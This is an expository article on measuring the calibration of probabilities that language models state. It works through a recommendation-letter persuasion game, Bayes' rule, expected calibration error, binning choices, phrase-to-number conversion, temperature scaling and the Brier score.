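# Calibration of the posterior beliefs that language models state, and the expected calibration error

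## Stated posteriors, calibration and the two meanings of commitment

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the forecast events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots. A user can include evidence in the prompt (the model's text input), such as a patient's test results or a letter of recommendation, and ask for the probability of some conclusion. The probability the model writes is its stated posterior, also called a verbalized posterior belief. It is "posterior" because it comes after the evidence. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency.

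Calibration matters because people need to know how far to trust what a model tells them, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) argued in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. But models now make decisions as well as answer questions, and a well-calibrated number is of limited use if the model doesn't act on it. This has led to interest in the further claim that putting commitment into words brings a model's stated beliefs and its chosen actions closer together. "Commitment" has two meanings here, which a small example helps to distinguish.

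### Bayes' rule and the recommendation letter

In a standard example from the economics of persuasion, a professor writes letters of recommendation to an employer. One student in three is strong and the rest are weak. The professor knows which students are strong, but the employer sees only whether each student has a letter. The professor recommends every strong student and recommends weak students with probability 0.4. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, had two learning programs play this game, and Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, had language models play both roles.

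Before any letter arrives, the employer should give each student a prior probability of 1/3 of being strong. The easiest way to see how a letter changes this prior is to count the students in a typical group of 90, as follows.

| | Letter | No letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Weak | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 36 | 90 |

Of the 54 students with a letter, 30 are strong, which is 5/9 or about 56%. Of the 36 without one, none are. Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. It multiplies the prior probability of a state by the probability of the evidence in that state, and divides by the overall probability of the evidence:

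P(strong | letter) = P(strong) × P(letter | strong) / P(letter)

Here P(letter) is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 3/5, so the posterior is (1/3 × 1) / (3/5) = 5/9. For a student without a letter, the numerator is 1/3 × 0, so the posterior is 0. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each case occurs, equals the prior: 3/5 × 5/9 + 2/5 × 0 = 1/3. The reference posterior is the probability that Bayes' rule gives when the prior and the process that produces the evidence are both known. A perfect reasoner with the employer's information would state this probability.

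The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student, loses 1 by hiring a weak one and gets 0 by hiring nobody. An employer with only the prior should hire no one, because hiring would bring 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 per student on average. Hiring a student with a letter brings 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9 on average. Hiring is therefore the best response to the letter, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff under the belief, even though four letters in nine praise a weak student. With these payoffs, any posterior above 1/2 justifies hiring. If the employer lost 2 instead of 1 on a weak hire, the break-even point would rise to 2/3 and the employer should turn away every student, even though the posterior would still be 5/9.

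The professor could recommend weak students at a rate higher than 0.4. If the rate is q, the posterior after a letter is 1/(1 + 2q), which falls to the break-even value of 1/2 when q reaches 1/2. Sreenivas and Larson give this as the professor's best rate when each hire pays him 1, since two students in three then get the job, against one in three under honest letters. (The result assumes that an employer with nothing to gain or lose will hire.) At 0.4 the professor places 60% of his students, and the employer earns 1/15 per student, compared with 1/3 under honest letters. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same game to explain the obedience constraint, the condition that the receiver must benefit from following the message. A rate above 1/2 violates this constraint, and the employer no longer hires on the professor's recommendation.

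### How to ask a model for its belief

To give a language model the employer's role, a researcher writes the prior, the professor's habits and the letter into the prompt and asks for the probability that the student is strong. The simplest reply is a single number. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask for one in medical cases, where the state is whether the patient has a disease.

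The wording of such requests differs from study to study, sometimes in ways that affect what the number means. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and describes 70 as "moderately confident", which ties the number to a degree of assurance without mentioning a frequency of seven cases in ten. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) deliberately varies both the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100%, 0 to 10) and the key noun ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"). In both studies the number is the probability that the model's own answer to a question is correct, whereas in the letter game it concerns a student.

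If a student can only be strong or weak, a single number is enough, because the probability of "weak" is 1 minus the probability of "strong". If students could be strong, middling or weak, 5/9 for "strong" would leave open how the other 4/9 divides. The researcher would have to ask for a distribution, which gives each state a probability and adds up to 1. Games with hidden cards or hidden roles also need a distribution, so *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) defines a player's belief as a distribution over the game's hidden variables.

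People more often use phrases, and models can too. A phrase such as "likely" must be converted to a number before it can be scored. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, each with a range, in which "Likely" covers 0.6 to 0.7 and "Unlikely" 0.3 to 0.4. *Calibration Is Not Enough* converts phrases with a fixed table in which "Likely" is 0.7 and "Unlikely" is 0.2, so the same word can stand for different probabilities in different studies. Free-form hedges are harder to convert. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "I am not very sure", which a hand-written rule or a second model might convert to 0.3, and warns that such phrasing may reflect a learned style of communication. Human readers agree more closely on some phrases. According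 to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), their numerical readings of five expressions, from "very unlikely" through "possible" to "very likely", overlap enough for the expressions to serve in standard scales for medicine and intelligence work.

Phrases are also less precise than numbers. In one version of their experiment, Lin and colleagues used five words that each covered a fifth of the scale, and converted each word back to the midpoint of its range. A posterior of 5/9 would fall under the middle word and be converted to 0.5, the point at which the employer is indifferent between hiring and not hiring. A rounding error of 0.06 may be tolerable in a study of calibration, but here it removes the reason for the employer's decision.

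Researchers can also estimate a model's uncertainty without asking the model to state it. They can use the probability that the model assigns to each token, the word or piece of a word that it might produce next. Lin and colleagues point out that these probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, so a true claim with many paraphrases can get a low probability in every one of them. Researchers can also use a probe, a small statistical model that predicts the hidden state from the language model's internal activity. Either estimate can differ from the posterior that the model states.

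### Three questions about a stated posterior

Suppose a model in the employer's role states a posterior of "5/9" for a student with a letter. We can ask whether such stated posteriors match frequencies, whether they match the reference posterior, and whether the model's action follows from them. These questions require different data, and their answers can differ.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so measuring it requires many cases with known outcomes. A single student is either strong or weak, and neither outcome can show that a stated probability of 5/9 was wrong. If the model stated 5/9 for several hundred students, however, a researcher can count how many turned out to be strong and compare that fraction with 5/9. She does not need to know how the professor writes his letters. This makes calibration the natural test for medical diagnoses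 or trivia questions, where nobody can compute the right probability.

Comparison with the reference posterior requires that knowledge, but it can then be made case by case. The reference posterior for a student with a letter is 5/9, so a model that states 0.8 is off by 0.24, whether or not the student is strong. A model that always states the reference posterior will be calibrated in the long run, because 5/9 of the students with letters are strong. However, a calibrated model does not necessarily state the reference posterior. A model that states 1/3 for every student is also calibrated, since a third of all students are strong, even though it ignores the information in the letters.

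Checking whether a model's actions match its beliefs requires a decision and some account of the payoffs. A model that states 5/9 and then declines to hire has a calibrated and correct belief but fails to act on it. A model that states 0.9 for every student with a letter and hires them all has an inflated belief, but its action follows from that belief. Yamin and colleagues make this distinction by separating the true posterior of the environment, the subjective belief on which an agent acts, and the belief that a researcher elicits by asking. They note that an agent may sincerely hold an inaccurate belief, and that a model may also state probabilities that have little to do with its decisions. In their design, the model states its belief in one conversation and chooses its action in another, so that neither answer can influence the other.

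*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an action departs from a belief by the expected value that the action loses against the best single action under that belief. In the letter game, refusing to hire at a belief of 5/9 loses 1/9, while hiring at a belief of 1/3 loses 1/3, three times as much. The calculation requires payoffs, which the researcher may state in the prompt or infer from the model's behaviour, as Okcu and colleagues do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) states the payoffs in three equivalent ways: as a probability threshold for acting, as relative penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet at given odds. The employer's threshold of 1/2 corresponds to equal penalties, or to a bet at even money. An agent that maximizes its expected payoff would make the same choices under all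 three descriptions, so any difference in a model's choices comes from the framing.

This matters beyond good decisions because a stated posterior is text, and calling it a belief claims something more. Wilder, in an essay on what he calls "LLM psychology", argues that the word "belief" is useful for a system only if it helps an observer predict what the system will do. He adds that such a test needs a normative standard, an account of how a rational agent's beliefs and actions should fit together, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could rationalize any behaviour. In the letter game, the best response is that standard.

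### Two readings of "verbalized commitment"

In the economics of persuasion, the sender makes the commitment. Before the professor sees the student, he fixes a signalling rule, which sets out what message to send in each state, and the employer knows this rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) describes the standard model, credits it to Kamenica and Gentzkow, and stresses that the receiver knows the sender's policy and is "rational and Bayesian".

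The figure of 5/9 depends on this assumption. An employer who does not know the rate of 0.4 cannot apply Bayes' rule. If she knows only that strong students always get letters, the posterior could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. A professor who had not committed to the rate would also have no reason to keep to it. Each hire gives him a payoff of 1 whatever the student's quality, so he would do better to write a letter for every weak student. An employer who expects this will ignore letters and hire nobody. When the receiver is a language model, a researcher can tell it the sender's rule in the prompt, which Li and colleagues call the "verbalized commitment assumption".

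In the other sense, commitment involves a single agent, which first writes down how probable it takes each state to be and then chooses an action with that text in its context. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) builds such an agent for text-based games. One model writes the belief as a list of short claims, each with a label from an ordered scale of probability words, and another model chooses the action based on that list instead of the full history of the game. In related work, Sobotka and colleagues compare beliefs that stay inside the model with beliefs that the prompt spells out.

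Announcing the professor's rule gives the employer information she lacked. It determines the reference posterior and may change the belief she ought to state and the action she ought to take. Writing down "5/9" tells her nothing new about the student or the professor, so the reference posterior does not change, but it can affect whether she works out a posterior at all and whether her decision depends on it. A finding that announced rules improve a model's decisions would therefore not be evidence that writing down beliefs does, or vice versa. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* combines the two interventions in the employer's prompt, which contains both the professor's writing style and an instruction to guess the student's quality before deciding, so a change in behaviour under that prompt could come from either.

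Okcu and colleagues use "commitment" in a sense unrelated to either reading. Their "action commitment" is the point in a model's written reasoning after which its preferred action no longer changes. It can occur without anyone announcing a rule or writing down a belief. They find it by interrupting the reasoning at many places and forcing a choice at each.

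## How expected calibration error is computed for stated posteriors

Expected calibration error needs two pieces of information about each case: the probability that the model stated, and whether the event was true. Most existing benchmarks can supply both, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out. In the letter game the event is "this student is strong". Let C be the probability that the model states for a student, and let Z be 1 if the student is strong and 0 if not. In these symbols, the average gap between stated probability and frequency is

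ECE = E | Pr(Z = 1 | C) − C |

Pr(Z = 1 | C) is the probability that the event is true, given that the model stated C. Subtracting C gives the gap at that value. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a stated value that is 0.1 too high counts as much as one that is 0.1 too low. E is the average of these gaps over all the values the model states, weighted by how often it states each. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition in this form for models that state confidence in their own answers.

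Nobody can observe Pr(Z = 1 | C) directly. If C can take any value between 0 and 1, a researcher may never see the same value twice. The usual remedy is to pool cases with similar stated probabilities into bins. With N cases and B bins, the estimate is

ECE ≈ Σ (n_b / N) × | freq(b) − conf(b) |, summed over the bins b = 1, …, B

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b, freq(b) is the fraction of them that are true, and conf(b) is the average probability the model stated for them.

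The estimate comes from *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), which used ten bins to test programs that sort cases into two classes. The paper compared the stated probability of one fixed class with how often that class occurred. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the estimate its main measure and used it to show that newer neural networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. It also changed the event, comparing the probability of the network's preferred answer with how often that answer was correct.

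### Twenty cases worked through

Suppose a model states the probability that each of twenty students is strong. It states 0.9 for ten of them, seven of whom are strong, and 0.6 for the other ten, six of whom are strong.

| Stated probability | Cases | True | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of cases | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

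The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.10. All of the error comes from the upper group, but the ECE alone doesn't show this. Pakdaman Naeini and his co-authors therefore also reported the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.2 here.

A reliability diagram shows the gaps separately. It plots observed frequency against stated probability, and a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) marks perfect calibration. In the example, the lower group's point is on the diagonal at (0.6, 0.6), and the upper group's point is at (0.9, 0.7), 0.2 below the diagonal. The ECE is the average of these vertical distances, weighted by the number of cases at each point. The diagram does not show the weights, as Guo and colleagues warn, so many researchers print a histogram of the stated probabilities beside it.

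When a model states a posterior for a fixed event, a point below the diagonal means only that the model gave the event too high a probability. The usual reading, that the model is overconfident, holds only when the number is the model's confidence in its preferred answer. Suppose a model gives each student in a group a 0.2 probability of being "strong", and only 5% of them are. The point lies below the diagonal, but the model was underconfident that the students were weak.

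Twenty cases are also far too few. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, the number of strong students in each group would vary by chance, and any deviation, up or down, would add to the ECE. For two groups of ten rated at 0.9 and 0.6, such a model would get an ECE of about 0.095 on average, so the 0.10 in the example is no evidence of miscalibration. With a thousand cases in each group, that average falls to about 0.01. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes this upward bias in general and notes that its size can differ between models, which makes comparisons unsafe when samples are small. The paper corrects for the bias by subtracting an approximation of it from the estimate. A simpler check is to simulate outcomes from the model's stated probabilities and see how large an ECE chance alone produces.

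### From the model's reply to a usable number

The researcher has to turn each reply into a probability before averaging. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) asked three language models to sort film reviews by sentiment, short texts by emotion, and requests to a voice assistant by purpose. Their prompt for film reviews asked for a label, then a confidence in that label, and then the probability of every label, in a format a program could read. For one favourable review, a model gave 0.99 to "positive" and 0.01 to "negative".

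The way a model is asked for a probability affects the probability it states. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models for the probability of a hypothesis before and after a new sentence, using separate calls. Models gave either a single estimate or five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. In all 15 set-ups, the averages fell at the extreme ends of the scale less often than the single estimates did, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. In some set-ups, however, the averages also moved much less in response to the new sentence. The data recorded only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability, so Jhang could check whether a model moved in the right direction but could not compute an ECE, which requires outcomes.

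Some replies contain no usable probability. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues found that models sometimes declined to judge a text's sentiment, apparently because of their safety training, and sometimes surrounded the numbers with extra text that the program could not read. The researchers reran the same prompt or a slightly changed one until further attempts stopped helping, then dropped the cases that still failed. Of the 2,000 test texts in the emotion task, they dropped 16 for Mixtral, seven for Claude v2 and none for Claude v3. They then repeated the comparison on the cases that all three models had answered.

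Losses this small are harmless. But if a model refuses mainly the difficult cases, dropping them can make it look better calibrated than it is. Coverage can also differ between methods. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) had 1,166 stated confidences but 2,400 estimates from a probe of the model's internal activity. To compare the methods fairly, it used only the 842 questions for which every method produced a value.

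A reply may also give probabilities that do not add up to 1. Small discrepancies come from rounding. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) allows each probability an error of half a unit in its last decimal place, so three probabilities with two decimals each may add up to anything from 0.985 to 1.015. It then divides each probability by the total and keeps the original reply. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) divides by the total whenever the probabilities do not add up to 1. If a model states 0.7 for "strong" and 0.5 for "weak", this gives 0.58 and 0.42. Dividing by the total is harmless when it corrects a rounding error, but in this example the researcher is scoring a belief that the model never stated.

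It seems better to ask the model for probabilities that add up to 1 than to rescale them afterwards. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), removing this instruction clearly worsened calibration. Dividing the probabilities by their total afterwards sometimes gave better calibration than leaving the arithmetic to the model, but the probabilities were then worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on questions without a fixed list of answers.

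Answers on unusual scales also need to be converted to probabilities. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) varied the range offered in the prompt and mapped each one linearly onto 0 to 1. An answer of 18 on a scale from 0 to 20 becomes 0.9, and an answer of 90 on a scale from 60 to 100 becomes 0.75. The second conversion makes sense if the model treats 60 as "no confidence", as the prompt instructed. But Dai and Wang found that answers on this scale still clustered near the top, so an answer of 90 may represent 90% confidence. Researchers who want a posterior should ask for it on a scale where the numbers are already probabilities.

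### Which event to score

Even with only two possible states, the ECE can depend on whether the researcher scores the probability of "strong" or the probability of whichever state the model rates more likely. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes these two definitions of calibration as equivalent in the binary case, but a simple example shows a difference. Suppose a model states a 0.8 probability of "strong" for half of the students, of whom 90% are strong, and 0.2 for the other half, of whom 30% are strong. Scored on "strong", the model is off by 0.1 in both groups, so its ECE is 0.10. Scored on the likelier state, its confidence is always 0.8, and it is right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. That averages 80%, so its ECE is 0. An employer who wants to know how many strong students to expect needs the score for "strong".

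The difference grows with the number of states. Scoring only the top state ignores how the model divides the remaining probability, which can matter for a decision. Scoring every state uses the whole distribution, but most of the probabilities are close to zero and nearly right. The voice-assistant task, for example, has 60 possible purposes. Suppose a model always gives 0.9 to one purpose and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the rest. If its top choice is correct 70% of the time and the misses are also spread evenly, its ECE for the top state is 0.20. Pooling all 60 probabilities from every case lowers the ECE to about 0.007, although the model's replies are the same.

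Either score can be legitimate if the researcher says which one they used. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), which has models give several answers with a probability for each, reports both the ECE of the top-ranked answer and the ECE of all answers pooled. It also reports a third ECE for the whole set, which compares the total probability of the listed answers with how often the correct answer is among them. For a distribution over a few meaningful states, a separate ECE for each state is often easier to interpret than a pooled one.

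All of these versions assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. In the letter game, the researcher knows which students are strong because she created them. In other tasks, the outcomes may come from another model. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) checked whether errors in the recorded answers affected its ECE by keeping only the 1,028 of 1,065 items on which an independent model agreed with the recorded answer. The ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.138, so the disputed items had little influence on it.

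### Bins for models that prefer round numbers

The estimate depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Equal-width bins divide the scale into equal intervals, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-count bins, also called equal-mass or equal-frequency bins, each hold the same number of cases, so their intervals vary in width. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* applied five binning rules to the same data and got estimates from 0.133 to 0.156 for the model's original confidences. The original confidences had the highest error under every rule, and the two methods of correcting them always ranked in the same order. However, the gap between the two methods was 0.031 with five equal-width bins but 0.014 with ten equal-count bins.

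Changing the number of bins can nearly erase a difference in ECE between two confidence measures. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 with 15 bins, and the internal probe had 0.050. With 10 bins, the figures were 0.033 and 0.034. Reporting only the 15-bin results would suggest a clear advantage for stated confidence that the 10-bin results do not support.

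Language models make the choice of bins harder because they state so few different values. Dai and Wang asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions of knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its stated confidences. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases. With ten equal-width bins, most bins therefore hold few cases or none.

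Round numbers also often fall on the boundaries between bins. Guo and colleagues include the upper end of each interval, so 0.9 goes in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, while *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* includes the lower end, so 0.9 goes in the bin from 0.9 to 1. Taken literally, the first convention leaves a stated probability of 0 without a bin. This didn't matter for Guo and colleagues, because the probability of a network's preferred answer cannot be 0. In the letter game, however, 0 is the correct posterior for every student without a letter, or two students in five. A researcher who copied the formula without adding 0 to the lowest bin would therefore leave out every correct answer about those students.

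Equal-count bins avoid the empty intervals. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses them for this reason and sets the number of bins by a formula that gives 11 for 1,000 cases. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that they also bring the estimate closer to the true calibration error, but it tested image classifiers, whose confidences vary almost continuously. When a language model states the same number hundreds of times, equal-count bins have to split identical answers arbitrarily between bins.

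Seven of the ten students rated at 0.9 are strong, so the gap is 0.2 when all ten share a bin. If the sorting happens to put five strong students in one bin, and two strong and three weak students in the next, the frequencies are 1.0 and 0.4 and the gaps are 0.1 and 0.5. The average gap rises to 0.3, although the model has not changed. The researcher can prevent this by keeping identical answers in the same bin.

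If a model uses only twenty or so values, the simplest solution is to give each value its own bin. The estimate then follows the definition directly. It keeps 0.85 and 0.9 separate, so overestimates at one value cannot offset underestimates at another. Frequencies for rarely used values will be unreliable, but those values also carry little weight. A result that holds for only one choice of bins deserves little trust.

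### Scoring against the outcome or against the reference posterior

In the letter game the researcher knows both the outcome and the reference posterior, so she could score the model against either. ECE uses the outcome. She could instead average, over all students, the distance between each stated probability and the reference posterior. That average is useful, but it is not ECE, because it does not first pool the students to whom the model gave the same number.

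For example, the model that states 1/3 for every student has an ECE of 0. Its distance from the reference posterior is 2/9 for students with a letter and 1/3 for those without, an average of 4/15, or about 0.27. As long as the model's number depends only on the evidence, the average distance from the reference posterior is at least as large as the ECE, because errors in opposite directions can cancel only when the researcher pools cases.

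A practical advantage of the reference posterior is that it does not depend on which outcome happens to occur. In an example from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), a market has three possible states, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the evidence raises the probability of the first to 0.94. One of the other states is the true one in about 6% of such cases, which adds noise to any score based on outcomes.

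When reference posteriors are available, a researcher can estimate ECE by keeping the bins and replacing the observed frequency in each with the average reference posterior of its cases. This average has the same expected value as the observed frequency but less random noise. The resulting estimate measures calibration in the ordinary sense. The average distance between stated and reference posteriors is a different quantity, because it also counts information that the model failed to use, but papers call both "calibration error".

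### Turning phrases into numbers

A fixed table converts each vague phrase to a single number, as if the phrase were precise. Wang, Lam and colleagues instead represent each phrase by a probability distribution. "Maybe", for example, could be a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which is symmetrical, peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. They take the distributions from surveys that asked radiologists how they understand such phrases.

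Each case then counts partly in several bins. With five equal-width bins, a "Maybe" puts about 30% of its weight in the middle bin, 25% in each of the two beside it, and 10% in each of the outer two. The rest of the calculation is the same, except that it uses weighted averages instead of simple ones. The paper applies the method to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, treating the X-ray report as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the truth, and also applies it to language models.

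The ECE from this method is not directly comparable with the ECE from the fixed table. Suppose a model answers "Maybe" every time and the event is true half the time. If the table assigns 0.5 to "Maybe", the ECE is 0. Under the Beta(2, 2) reading, the ECE is about 0.19, because the calculation treats each "Maybe" as a random draw from that distribution, and the event is true half the time whether the draw is 0.2 or 0.8. The second figure therefore includes the vagueness of the word itself. This may be appropriate for studying how readers will interpret the word, but the figure should not be compared with the ECE of a model that states numbers.

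Both methods also require choosing whose understanding of the phrase to use. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 language models, ten times each, what probability they attach to each of 11 expressions, and compared the answers with average readings from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher probabilities than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%.

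That difference alone can determine whether a model looks calibrated. If events that a model calls "possible" happen half the time, the error is 0.01 using the probability the model assigns to the word and 0.13 using the probability people assign to it. The model's probability is the right one for testing whether it uses words consistently with the facts, but people's probability is better for predicting whether a person will be misled.

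Some models don't have a stable numerical reading of a phrase. The same study gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5's were 15 points off and Llama 3 8B's almost 28. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four of the 19 models did worse. For such models, no table can recover a dependable posterior from a phrase. The study used a single wording for each kind of question, so other prompts might give somewhat different figures.

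### The re-softmax problem

Researchers who find a model miscalibrated often try to correct its numbers afterwards. The most common method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found to work well for neural networks. Such a network first gives each possible answer i an unbounded score z_i, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number τ, the temperature, before this step:

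p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

A temperature τ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together and makes the network less confident, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. The researcher chooses τ using a set of cases with known outcomes and applies it to new ones.

A model's text contains probabilities but no logits. Putting the stated probabilities into the softmax formula in place of z is a mistake that Wang, Szarvas and colleagues call re-softmaxing, because it treats numbers that already behave like softmax probabilities as raw scores. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far apart the outputs can be. With τ = 1 and K possible states, no output can exceed e / (K − 1 + e), where e is about 2.718. With two states, a stated probability of 1 therefore becomes about 0.73. With the 60 purposes in the voice-assistant task, it becomes about 0.04.

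A well-chosen temperature can undo some of the flattening, but its value is then misleading. The stated probabilities on the film reviews were overconfident, so the temperature should have been above 1. When the researchers put the probabilities straight into the formula, the best temperature was only 0.31 because it offset the flattening from the second softmax. A value that low would normally indicate that the model was underconfident.

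The researcher first turns the stated probabilities back into scores by taking their logarithms. This is enough because adding the same constant to every score does not change the softmax output. Dividing the scores by the temperature τ and applying softmax then raises each probability to the power 1/τ and divides by the new total. With two states, this raises the odds to the power 1/τ. A temperature of 2 therefore takes the square root of the odds, so a stated 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, or 0.75. A stated 0.8 becomes 2/3, and 0.5 does not change. A stated probability of exactly 0 has no logarithm, so the researcher must replace it with a small positive number, and the choice of that number can affect the result.

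With this correction, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of all three models on all three tasks. The largest improvement was for Mixtral on the emotion task, from 16.9% to 4.9%. For Claude v3 on the film reviews, the ECE fell from 5.2% to 1.0%, but the largest gap in any single bin rose from 45% to 52.5%. The corrected figures describe the model together with the correction, so a user who reads the model's reply still sees the uncorrected number.

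## What a low calibration error does not show

In the letter game, an employer who learns nothing from the letters and states 1/3 for every student has an ECE of 0, the same as an employer who states the reference posteriors of 5/9 and 0. ECE does not depend on whether the evidence supports a finer division of the cases.

### Discrimination and the Brier score

The Brier score separates these two employers. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability C and the outcome Z, so lower is better:

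Brier score = average of (C − Z)²

If the employer always states 1/3, the squared error is (1/3 − 1)² = 4/9 for each strong student and (1/3)² = 1/9 for each weak student. A third of the students are strong, so the average is 1/3 × 4/9 + 2/3 × 1/9 = 2/9, or 0.222.

The employer who states the reference posteriors gives each student without a letter a probability of 0 of being strong. These students are all weak, so they add nothing to her score. Among students with a letter, 5/9 are strong and add (4/9)² each, and 4/9 are weak and add (5/9)² each, for an average of 20/81. Three in five students have a letter, so her score is 3/5 × 20/81 = 4/27, or about 0.148.

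The difference of 0.074 comes from discrimination, which is how well the stated probabilities separate strong students from weak ones. If we group the cases by stated probability, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated probability and frequency, so it is close to an ECE with squares in place of absolute values. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and no forecaster can change it. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It is 0 for an employer who puts all students in one group. For the employer who uses the letters, it is 3/5 × (5/9 − 1/3)² + 2/5 × (0 − 1/3)² = 2/27, or 0.074.

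The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If an event has probability p and she states c, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is smallest when c equals p. ECE is not proper, because an employer who knows that the posterior is 5/9 can state 1/3 for everyone without raising her ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point about question answering, where a model can push its ECE toward zero by stating its overall accuracy every time.

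Researchers often report discrimination separately as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A constant forecast gets 0.5. In the letter game, a strong student always has a letter. A weak student has no letter 60% of the time and ties with the strong student the other 40%, so the reference posteriors get 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8.

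The table adds two employers who read the letters but state the wrong posteriors. The last column assumes each employer hires whenever her stated posterior is above 1/2.

| Stated with a letter | Stated without | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Payoff per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5/9 | 0 | 0 | 0.148 | 0.8 | 1/15 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.8 | 1/15 |
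| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.447 | 0.363 | 0.8 | −1/3 |

Someone choosing an adviser by ECE would prefer the employer who always states 1/3 to the one who states 0.7 and 0.1, and would earn nothing. AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, so it does not show that the employer who states 0.9 and 0.6 hires everybody and loses money. The Brier score ranks the four employers sensibly, but it mixes two kinds of error, and a score of 0.165 alone does not show how much of the error a simple correction of the stated probabilities would remove.

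Training can also improve a model's calibration without improving its discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. The reward for each response added a point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. The model's ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, yet its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

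Wang, Luo and colleagues trace this to the confidences the model stated before training. Fewer than 5% were below 0.5, and the model's wrong answers also came with high confidence. They prove that the training signal for a given confidence is proportional to how often the model states it. A model that rarely states low confidences therefore has little chance to learn when to use them, even though a proper scoring rule makes honest confidences optimal.

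### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.9 that each of ten students is strong, and seven of them are. For ten other students it states 0.6, and nine of them are strong. If each group has its own bin, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, so the ECE is 0.25. If both groups share one bin, the average stated probability is 0.75 and the frequency of strong students is 16/20, or 0.8, so the ECE is 0.05. The overestimates in the first group offset most of the underestimates in the second.

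Merging bins never raises the estimated ECE, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. A researcher could therefore make a model look better calibrated by using few bins.

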